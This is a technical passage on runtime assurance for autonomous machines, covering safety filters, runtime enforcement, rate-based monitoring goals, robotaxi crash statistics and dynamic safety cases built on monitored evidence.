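In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace applied the Simplex idea to a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Three monitors estimate the same distance without machine learning: one from GPS, one from the painted line detected in images, and one from acceleration measurements. The software continually selects the estimate with the highest confidence.

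A contingency manager then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It bases the choice on the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would stop. The slow command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, which helps determine when to end an intervention.

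To provoke errors, Cofer's team trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, so the design can contain a faulty network in at least these cases. The team doesn't report the number of runs or the rates of missed errors and needless stops, so we can't judge from these demonstrations how reliable the design is.

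The team used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the software that selects a monitor, with proofs of correctness. The proofs cover the decisions but can't ensure that the position estimates are right. Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, because the safety goal depends mostly on one distance, but it is harder for a rover that has to recognise people.

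### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command, even when a small correction would be enough. A minimal-change filter instead looks for the command closest to the requested one that keeps the machine recoverable. As *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) explains, such a filter intervenes only when necessary and otherwise passes the command through unaltered. A common form of the rule is

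choose the u closest to u_des for which dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here u_des is the requested command, u is the command sent to the machine, and γ sets how quickly the machine may use up its margin. When h reaches zero, the rule prevents h from falling further.

Ignoring the 0.3 s delay, the rover's margin on dry ground is h = d − 0.8 − v²/4. If u is the rover's acceleration and γ is 1 per second, the rule becomes

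u ≤ 2(h/v − 1)

At 2 m/s, it gives these limits:

| Distance to the pallet | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3.8 m | 2 m | 0 (no speeding up) |
| 2.8 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 1.8 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the advanced controller already requests braking at 1.5 m/s² when the pallet is 2.8 m away, the filter changes nothing. Under the same assumptions, a Simplex switch with no extra margin would leave the advanced controller in control until the pallet is 1.8 m away and then brake fully. The filter acts more gently but starts earlier, so it changes each command "as little as possible" but does not minimize intervention over the whole trip. Raising γ to 2 per second would let the rover hold its speed until the pallet is 2.8 m away.

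Engineers have to prove that in every recoverable state, the machine can carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule. On dry ground, full braking always satisfies it, because the limit never drops below −2 m/s² while h is at least zero. On wet clay, the brakes can slow the machine by only 1 m/s², so at 2 m/s no available command satisfies the rule once the pallet is closer than 2.8 m. The filter therefore depends on the correct value for grip, as the alarm distance does.

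Designers can combine filtering with switching. The research agenda that lists the fallbacks suggests restricting individual actions when a problem is local and handing over control when uncertainty is high or an assumption fails.

### Editing a sequence of actions

Some controllers issue distinct commands, such as "cruise" or "brake", instead of a number. Runtime enforcement edits the sequence of commands before it reaches the machine. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer that can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one that the controller never issued.

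The requirement is written as a hybrid automaton, which is a set of modes, each with equations for how quantities change and conditions for staying or leaving. The controller issues a command once a second. The enforcer checks each command against the current mode, then computes how the machine will move before the next one. If a condition is about to fail between commands, the enforcer acts at that moment.

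In their example, a car with a faulty cruise controller must stay more than 10 m behind a vehicle moving at a steady 13.9 m/s. Without the enforcer, the controller's commands eventually bring the car too close. With it, the enforcer makes four changes:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Controller's command | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | accelerate | delays it until 1.29 s |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | none | inserts "cruise" |
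| 9.00 | 79.2 | accelerate | suppresses it |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | none | inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 s, the gap is 55.6 m and the car is slowing towards the other vehicle's speed. The enforcer took 4.67 ms on average to respond to a command, which is fast enough for one command a second. But the test was a single simulated run with no sensor noise. Sarwar and colleagues leave noise and tests on physical hardware to future work. The method works only for classes of automata whose reachable states a program can calculate.

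Sarwar and colleagues call a requirement enforceable if every permitted state has at least one action that leads to another permitted state. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because their model always allows the enforcer to do nothing, which leaves the state unchanged at that instant. A rover 0.81 m from a pallet and moving at 2 m/s would meet the condition even if it could not brake in time. The condition is useful only if every permitted state is already recoverable. In their cruise-control example, they base the modes on a curve of safe speeds that leaves room to brake.

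### Needless interventions and repeated switching

The enforcer in that example also intervenes much earlier than the 10 m goal requires. At 1 s, it blocks acceleration even though the other vehicle is faster and the gap is growing. When it inserts "decelerate" at 70 m, the car is moving at 19.4 m/s. A gap of about 25 m would have been enough according to the formula for the curve of safe speeds, which assumes braking at 6 m/s². Sarwar and colleagues require their enforcer to avoid unnecessary changes, but they define necessity by the automaton's modes, which are much stricter than the goal.

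Designers accept some needless interventions because the exact boundary of the recoverable set is hard to compute, and underestimating the set is safer than overestimating it. These interventions may make the rover drive slowly through areas it could cross at full speed, and may tempt site workers to switch the protection off.

The designer must also choose when the fallback returns control to the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. If a rover's system is unlatched, the fallback brakes until h is just above the threshold, the advanced controller accelerates again, and the rover approaches the pallet in a series of jerks. Each intervention also brings another delay before the brakes respond.

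A latched design can avoid this by returning control only when h exceeds, say, 0.5 m. But a rover that has stopped 0.8 m from the pallet has h = 0, and h won't change while both stand still. The rover would wait forever, so it also needs a tactic for backing away slowly, or a person who can release it.

### Fallbacks that create new hazards

A proof that the fallback works covers only the limits the engineers included. Suppose a car's detector fails on a motorway and the car stops in its lane, meeting its goal of not hitting anything ahead. A driver behind at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 101 m to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 m away, the driver hits it at about 18 m/s.

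Driving slowly to the hard shoulder would usually be safer, but the car then has to perceive the road for longer, and perception may be what has failed. Cofer's slow command is a similar compromise, since stopping an aircraft on a runway is also dangerous. Designers therefore need to check a fallback against all the important goals, including those that protect people behind the machine. Auto GCAS has a similar gap, because it monitors only the threat from the ground and its pull-up doesn't account for other aircraft.

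Some machines can't stop, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe holding circles for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. Their spacecraft example treats fuel as one of the limits, so the fallback is an orbit that needs no thrust. An aircraft in a holding circle keeps burning fuel, so its fallback is safe only for a limited time and has to include a way to land.

Standing still doesn't always protect the rover's goal either. If a worker keeps walking towards the stopped rover, the gap still falls below 0.8 m. The engineers could have the rover back away, but there may be someone behind it. They could instead change the goal to "the rover is stationary whenever anyone is within 0.8 m". Braking can guarantee this only if the engineers assume a limit on how fast people move. If they allow for someone running towards the rover at 5 m/s, the alarm distance is 8.9 m, and a rover that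 stopped for everyone within that distance would hardly ever move on a busy site.

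## Goals stated as rates, for one machine and for a fleet

The rover will sometimes come within 0.8 m of people, because a worker can always walk up to it after it has stopped. When engineers can't require a goal to hold every time, they can write a second goal that limits how often the first may fail, such as in at most 2% of encounters in any month. A single encounter can't show whether the rover meets this limit, so the monitor has to count encounters and failures over the month.

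### Requirements about other requirements

Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, named such goals "awareness requirements" and gave them a notation. These are requirements about the success or failure of other requirements, or of domain assumptions. In one example, the designers of a system that supplies goods assume that the suppliers are always open. The awareness requirement is that this assumption fails no more than 2% of the time in any one-month period.

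Most of the examples concern an ambulance dispatch system:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Never fail | Entering the details of an emergency never fails |
| Success rate | Searching the call database succeeds 95% of the time over a week |
| Two rates | Each day, 60% of ambulances arrive within 10 minutes and 80% within 15 |
| Limit on failures | Dispatching an ambulance fails at most once a week |
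| Trend | The success rate for avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances doesn't fall two months in a row |
| Time limit | The arrival update follows within 10 minutes of informing the driver |
| Second level | The weekly database requirement itself succeeds 75% of the time over a month |

The second level allows a graded response. If the database search misses its target for one week, the software can tag calls as possibly ambiguous. If the search misses the target in two weeks out of four, someone should investigate the database.

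A set of rates can also replace a fuzzy goal. Souza and colleagues approximate "as close as possible to 10 minutes" by requiring 60% of ambulances to arrive within 10 minutes, 80% within 12 and all within 15. Unlike a fuzzy score, these percentages are easy to check against dispatch records.

To monitor a rate, the software reports the start and end of each attempt at a goal, and whether it succeeded, failed or was cancelled. The monitor then computes

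success rate = successes / (successes + failures)

Cancelled attempts don't appear in this formula. A system that cancels every attempt it is about to fail would therefore have a perfect success rate, so the engineers also need a limit on cancellations.

Souza and colleagues ran their monitor on prepared scenarios in which each requirement was true, false or not yet decided, and it gave the right verdict every time. In a speed test, it handled 137 pairs of events a second, which is ample for dispatching ambulances. But these tests don't check whether a formula matches the English requirement it encodes. For example, the template for "at most x failures" requires the number of failures to be less than x, so with x = 1 it allows no failures.

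In another example, when too few ambulances arrive on time, the software messages all users and automatically lowers both targets by 10 percentage points, to 50% and 70%. The lower targets prevent repeated messages about the same problem but don't shorten patients' waits, so the original targets should stay on record.

### Estimating obstacle rates during operation

A low success rate doesn't identify the cause. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2017), in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, therefore monitor the obstacles, the conditions that defeat a goal. Their method has four steps:

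1. At regular intervals, such as once a second, the software starts a new check for each of the lowest-level obstacles. A check ends when the trace shows whether the obstacle occurred. The software groups the checks by the state the system was in when they started, and takes the highest share of occurrences in any group as the obstacle's rate.
2. It combines these rates up the goal model to estimate how often each high-level goal holds.
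3. It compares each estimate with the rate that the goal requires.
4. If an estimate is too low, it switches to a different set of countermeasures, which the engineers prepared in advance.

Suppose one obstacle blinds the rover's camera 5% of the time, another disables its range sensor 2% of the time, and either is enough to defeat the goal. The goal then holds with probability

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.931

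If the required rate is 95%, the rover needs another countermeasure. A worked example by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde uses the same two percentages. Before deployment, the software finds the combinations of obstacles that would prevent each goal from being met, so only the arithmetic has to be done during operation.

The multiplication is correct only if the obstacles are independent. If dust causes both, the goal could hold as much as 95% of the time, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic. The error is more serious when the range sensor is a backup for the camera, because the estimate then doesn't account for dust that disables both at once.

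The software chooses countermeasures by finding the lowest cost at which the goals reach their required rates, then picking the combination that does best at that cost. In a flood detection system with six possible countermeasures, the main goal had to hold 80% of the time. It held 52% of the time with no countermeasures and 81% with the chosen combination, which cost 2 on the engineers' scale. One combination that cost 4 reached only 77%, so adding countermeasures doesn't always help. Trying every combination is easy with six countermeasures (64 combinations) but not with 30 (about a billion).

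Cailliau and van Lamsweerde evaluated the method on a simulation of ambulance dispatching in Brussels, with 15 ambulances and 158 lowest-level obstacles. They ran three four-hour scenarios. In the first, rush-hour traffic delayed ambulances. In the second, the required rate for one goal rose from 50% at night to 80% by day. In the third, tired crews forgot to press the buttons that report their status. Each time, the software changed its countermeasures and the goal's estimated rate recovered. Choosing the countermeasures took about two minutes, which was 20 minutes of simulated time because the simulation ran at ten times normal speed.

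The evaluation shows that the whole loop can run, but the engineers had already prepared countermeasures for the simulated problems. One of the two rush-hour countermeasures did not change the dispatch software and only allowed ambulances more time to reach the hospital, which made part of the goal easier to meet.

### Why 3% observed can still mean 2%

Suppose the rover is allowed to miss its slowing-down goal in at most 2% of encounters. In one month it has 200 encounters and misses the goal in six, or 3%. The rover exceeded the limit that month, so a monitor that compares counts will report a violation, which is reasonable for a service contract. But the engineers usually want to know whether the rover's underlying failure rate is above 2%, and six failures in 200 encounters are weak evidence of that.

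If each encounter fails independently with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures in n encounters is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n−k)!)] pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With p = 0.02 and n = 200, the average is four failures, but the number varies:

| Failures in 200 encounters | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 43% |
| 4 or 5 | 36% |
| 6 or more | 21% |
| 8 or more | 5% |

A rover that meets the 2% limit exactly will therefore have six or more failures in about one month in five. To keep false alarms to one month in 20, the engineers would have to wait for eight failures, an observed rate of 4%. They would then miss many real problems, because a rover whose true rate rises to 3% reaches eight failures in only about one month in four. Telling 3% from 2% with the same false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection takes about 1,400 encounters, or seven months of data.

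Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 45%. "Any one-month period" also includes periods that start mid-month, which adds further chances for a false alarm. Failures also often cluster. If 40 of the 200 encounters took place on one dusty afternoon, they provide less evidence than 40 independent encounters would.

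A monitor can handle this uncertainty as it would an unfinished trace, by reporting a range. For six failures in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 1% to 6%. That range includes 2%, so the verdict on the underlying rate is "undecided".

Small counts are a particular problem for Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's method because it takes the highest rate among several states. Suppose an obstacle has a true rate of 2% in each of ten states, and the software has made 50 independent checks in each. More than half the time, at least one state will have an observed rate of 6% or more, and the software may then switch countermeasures unnecessarily. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde recommend waiting for enough observations and smoothing the estimates, but acknowledge that waiting limits how quickly the system can adapt.

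### What a record without failures shows

Now suppose the rover gets through all 200 encounters without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero. With a rate of p, the chance of a clean record over n independent encounters is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1−p) ≈ −p for small p. The resulting bound is known as the rule of three. For 200 encounters it is 1.5%, so a clean month shows, at 95% confidence, that the rover meets its 2% limit. The same rule gives the earlier bound of about 0.2% for the F-16's ground-avoidance system after 1,670 recoveries without a failure.

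One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. With one failure in 200 encounters, the bound is 2.4%, and the verdict goes back to "undecided".

The rule requires the most data for rare events such as road deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, applied it to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. He took human drivers to average about 100 million miles between fatal crashes. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show at 95% confidence that it does at least as well. At Waymo's pace in 2024, which Koopman put at 50,000 rides a week of about five miles each, that would have taken 23 years.

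The fleet then grew much faster than this calculation assumed. By September 2026 it had driven 271 million miles, according to a report linked in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). But its record was no longer free of fatal crashes. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them. That car bumped an empty, stationary Waymo.

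If this crash counts, the fleet needs about 470 million miles instead of 300 million. Koopman explains in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that some people want to count every crash, while others want to count only those where the robotaxi was at fault. Either rule can give a fair comparison if it is also applied to human drivers' crashes. Leaving out blameless robotaxi crashes while counting every crash by a human driver would favour the robotaxis.

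The choice matters a lot when the counts are tiny. Miller points out that this crash made up a third of a statistical case that Waymos are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers. At 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8.

### Pooling the records of many machines

A fleet gathers evidence much faster than one machine. Fifty rovers with 200 encounters each per month have 10,000 in total, enough to tell a failure rate of 3% from one of 2% almost every time. But the fleet's average can hide a dangerous machine. If 49 rovers fail in 1% of encounters and one with a loose sensor fails in 30%, the fleet's rate is 1.6%, which meets the limit.

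The engineers therefore need a goal for each rover and one for the fleet, and the individual goal needs a higher alarm threshold. If all fifty rovers had a true rate of 2%, a threshold of eight failures would cause two or three false alarms every month. A threshold of 11 would cause one about every eight months, and would still almost certainly catch the rover with the loose sensor, which would average 60 failures.

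### Comparing Waymo's fleet with human drivers

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports as its main result that the Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Between 2021 and 2024, the Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles in those cities and people drove about 222 billion.

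The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), gives these figures:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
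| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The human figures cover police-recorded crashes in the same urban areas and years. Waymo had to report much smaller incidents, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Across all the companies in the federal data, only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. The researchers left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use at the time.

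Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the overall difference, since the 95% interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The mix of cities doesn't explain it either, because Waymo's cars would have had about 192 crashes if they had crashed at the human rate in each city. They had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that cities differ in which crashes reach the police, which may partly explain San Francisco's smaller difference. Waymo's rate of injury crashes there was about 75% below the human rate, which fits that explanation.

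Other differences are harder to remove. The San Francisco comparison area includes Oakland, where Waymo's cars mostly didn't drive. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and there is no mileage data by speed limit to adjust for this. Overall, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were at risk. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk can be a real benefit to the public, unless robotaxis also add traffic.

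The study provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes during the study, but the expected number at the human rate was only 1.1. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same record.

### Koopman's objections and the replies

Koopman objects that software updates can introduce new defects, so miles driven with an old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Counting only the miles since the last update would avoid this problem but discard most of the data. A fleet that drives 15 million miles between updates could never show a rate below one fatal crash per 5 million miles.

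Teoh and colleagues reply that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, so the advantage has lasted through years of changes to the software and the service area. This is good evidence that past updates haven't made the cars much worse, but it can't rule out a serious defect in the next update. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant agrees that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging system. The participant still finds the calculation useful, because a safety claim that lacks enough evidence even under that assumption is overoptimistic.

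Koopman's second objection is that the baseline, the human average, includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, while Waymo's cars are new. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a fleet "safe". They consider it legitimate to compare robotaxis with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive. The first comparison helps determine whether replacing ordinary drivers would reduce crashes, and the second helps determine whether the software drives as well as it should.

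Koopman's point about deaths still stands, though the evidence on serious injuries has become much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 85%, even allowing for chance in a count of three.

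Koopman also warns that Waymo's results don't apply to other companies, and Teoh and colleagues agree. Teoh's team judged 41 crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor, serious enough to report to the police, but couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise hadn't published its mileage.

### What regulators ask for after deployment

IIHS's main criticism of the federal data is that it lacks mileage. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. An amendment in June 2025 raised the damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. But the regulator doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports unless a company volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does.

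Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require mileage reports by month, location and type of operation. They also ask for a marker on the main record of each crash, because they had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. Some companies had redacted entire descriptions. Reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow, and IIHS says the current system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

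Britain is still writing its rules for self-driving vehicles. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport consulted on a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide decisions on whether to authorise a vehicle. The department says the statement may also be used to monitor vehicles after authorisation. According to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), the statement will guide an annual evaluation of each fleet's performance, and the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

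The draft sets a higher baseline than the IIHS comparison. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* describes ten draft principles and a target of matching or exceeding "careful and competent" human drivers. The department's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), says the vehicles must meet a higher standard than the average driver. Police records can supply a crash rate for average drivers, but they don't identify which drivers were careful and competent, so someone will have to estimate the crash rate for those drivers.

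The British consultation also discusses the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. An older UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale and report critical ones to the approval authority.

Small fleets will be difficult to evaluate annually. If 100 vehicles each drove 40,000 miles in a year, they would have about six injury crashes at the human rate in the IIHS study, which is about 1.5 per million miles. The fleet could have no more than one such crash to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human rate. A fleet with half the human rate would achieve that in only about one year in five. Engineers could detect a change sooner from more frequent events, such as hard braking or breaches of a safe following distance. They can track these with safety performance indicators, which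 tie a measured quantity and a threshold to a claim about safety. But a fall in hard braking is evidence of fewer injuries only if the two are related in that fleet.

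## Using monitored goals as evidence in a safety case

The site manager has a summer of records from the rover's monitors and wants to know whether the rover is safe enough to work beside a new crew. The records alone aren't enough to decide this, so someone has to use them as evidence in a safety case, an argument set out so that other people can check it.

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s and borrowed ideas from KAOS, the method behind the rover's goal tree. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, publishes the current definition in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A GSN diagram starts with one broad claim and supports it with narrower ones. A strategy explains how the narrower claims add up to the broad one, and each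 branch ends in a reference to evidence, such as a test report. Other symbols record the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions that nobody has backed with evidence. Part of the rover's case might look like this:

- Claim 1: The rover is acceptably safe around people
  - Context: this building site, in daylight, at up to 2 m/s
  - Strategy: argue over each way the rover could hit someone
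    - Claim 2: The detector finds people reliably
      - Evidence: test results on labelled photographs
    - Claim 3: The rover can always stop in time
      - Assumption: the brakes can slow it at 2 m/s²
      - Evidence: braking tests on dry ground

The layout makes weak steps easier to find. A reviewer of this case would probably ask why tests on dry ground support a claim about a site with wet clay. But SCSC's standard warns that using GSN doesn't establish that the argument is true.

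### Claims and the goals beneath them

GSN uses the word "goal" for a claim in a safety case, which is different from a goal that a monitor checks. The claim that a car's detector finds traffic cones reliably, for example, covers everything the detector will do in the stated context, including in the future, so no program can verify it from a trace. The operational goal beneath it might be that the detector misses fewer than half of the cones within a set distance in each camera frame. A program can check that frame by frame if it can determine where the cones are.

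The goal can hold when the claim is false, or fail when the claim is true. If the detector fails only at night and the car drives only by day, the goal holds in every frame even though the claim is false. If the detector misses one half-hidden cone in a month, the goal fails once, but the claim may still be true because "reliably" doesn't mean "always". Engineers therefore need a rule for how a verdict on the goal affects the claim.

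### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs), each of which combines a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the quantity breaches the threshold, the claim is false, and the engineers have to correct the argument or the machine.

An SPI needs all three parts. Koopman and Kane's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects. That figure isn't an SPI until someone works out how good the camera has to be, given the vehicle's other sensors. Smooth cornering isn't an SPI either, even if passengers like it, unless a claim in the safety case depends on it.

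An SPI also differs from a monitor that triggers a fallback. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km. When a vehicle has such an incident, it may have no useful response. Only the fleet's history can show whether the incident was the one allowed or part of a trend.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure events that tend to come before harm, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor or unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what the lagging ones later recorded. A fleet operator could use this comparison to check whether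 hard braking predicts injuries. The comparison requires engineers to record which version of the system produced each set of data, so that they don't attribute an older version's results to a newer one.

Ratiu and colleagues stress that, although a breach by definition means the claim is false, the claim can also be false without a breach, because the indicator may catch only some of the ways the claim can fail. A large safety case also has far more claims than anyone can attach indicators to.

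### Safety cases that change during operation

Engineers traditionally finish a safety case before a system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that an argument that needs changing after deployment was invalid to begin with. This is strictly correct, but it doesn't help the people operating the system. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* (Habli) illustrates how far practice can differ from the documentation with pages from a Boeing 757 reference handbook, shown first clean and then with pilots' annotations.

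In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed an alternative, the dynamic safety case, which stays connected to the running system through a loop of four activities. Engineers identify the weakest points in the argument, monitor quantities relevant to them, analyse how the data affect confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system or the argument.

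Habli gives two examples of rules for the last step. One removes a branch of the argument when traffic density exceeds the limit that the branch assumes. The other creates an urgent task for an engineer when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. The second seems safer to automate, because after a program removes a branch, someone still has to decide whether the claim above it is still supported.

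Several groups have since built parts of this loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) applied the idea to software that changes its own configuration. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) computed measures of assurance for an aviation platform with a neural network, partly to inform the crew's safety observers. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a program that constantly re-evaluates the safety case and reports the result to the system, but must never take control of the system. This restriction is sensible because a safety case contains human judgements that nobody has verified the way engineers verify a fallback.

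Practical applications remain scarce, according to Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that share a workspace with people. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), one obstacle is how to keep measuring confidence once the system is running.

### A cone detector's record as an opinion

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, offer a way to calculate that confidence. They use subjective logic, which describes a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, belief that it is false (disbelief), and uncertainty. From r observations for the claim and s against it, the formulas are

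belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight that represents ignorance before any data arrive. Five observations for and five against give 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17. No observations give 0, 0 and 1. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases, so it would not distinguish mixed evidence from none.

The example is a function that helps a car drive through roadworks. In testing, its detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas turn these counts into a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. That uncertainty is implausibly low, because it reflects only the size of the test and not whether the test images resemble real roadworks. Herd and colleagues therefore use judgement to add more uncertainty.

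During operation, an SPI supplies new evidence. For each frame, the monitor divides the number of missed cones within a set distance by the number present. If the result is at least 0.5, the frame counts as a violation. Otherwise it counts as a success, even if there were no cones in it. After ten frames, the monitor converts the counts into an opinion with the same formulas:

| Violations in ten frames | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
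|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The software then updates the claim in two steps. It first combines the new evidence with the old, which for opinions like these means adding the counts. Then it moves some of the belief into disbelief, moving more when the window's opinion contains more disbelief. A clean window's opinion contains no disbelief, so the second step changes nothing.

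Herd and colleagues added the second step because counting alone can reward a bad window. Suppose they had raised the claim's uncertainty to 0.2, leaving a belief of 0.77 and a disbelief of 0.03. This opinion carries as much weight as only eight observations, so ten new frames change it a lot:

| Claim about the detector | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
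| After a clean window | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| After two violations, counting only | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| After two violations, with the penalty | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With counting only, belief rises slightly even though the detector missed at least half the cones in two frames out of ten. The last row assumes the penalty moves a fraction of the belief equal to the window's disbelief, 0.17. Herd and colleagues describe the penalty as proportional but don't give the formula.

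The method was tested in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. In a short night drive, some uncertainty remained because there were few frames. Belief and uncertainty changed in the intended directions, but the experiments didn't test whether a belief of, say, 0.8 corresponds to any particular performance on the road.

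### How much the cone example depends on its settings

The method deliberately departs from Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise a probability, because Herd and colleagues want a quick reaction to danger more than an accurate posterior. That is reasonable for an alarm, but it means the resulting belief should not be read as the probability that the claim is true.

They also say that a violation can never increase belief in the claim, but their argument covers only the penalty step. In the counting step, successes in the same window raise belief, and this increase can outweigh the penalty. If the starting uncertainty were 0.3 and the penalty worked as assumed above, a window with one violation would raise belief from 0.67 to 0.74.

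The starting uncertainty has an even larger effect on recovery. At 0.2, one clean window after the two violations brings belief back to where it began. At the original 0.001, the same two violations cut belief from 0.956 to about 0.80, and recovery takes almost 900 clean windows, or 15 minutes at ten frames a second. A violation lowers belief for longer when the claim has more evidence behind it, so an engineer who raises the starting uncertainty out of caution also makes belief recover faster.

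Another problem is that the test counted cones and the SPI counts frames, so the same threshold can be far too loose or far too strict, depending on how many cones are in view. Suppose a worse detector misses one cone in five. With ten cones in view, and if the misses are independent, it misses five or more in only about 3% of frames. Counting frames would therefore give it a score of about 0.97, higher than the 0.956 the better detector got by counting cones. With only one cone in view, a single miss is a violation. A detector with the tested recall of 95.66% would then have a violation in more than a third of its windows, even though it performs exactly as the claim allows.

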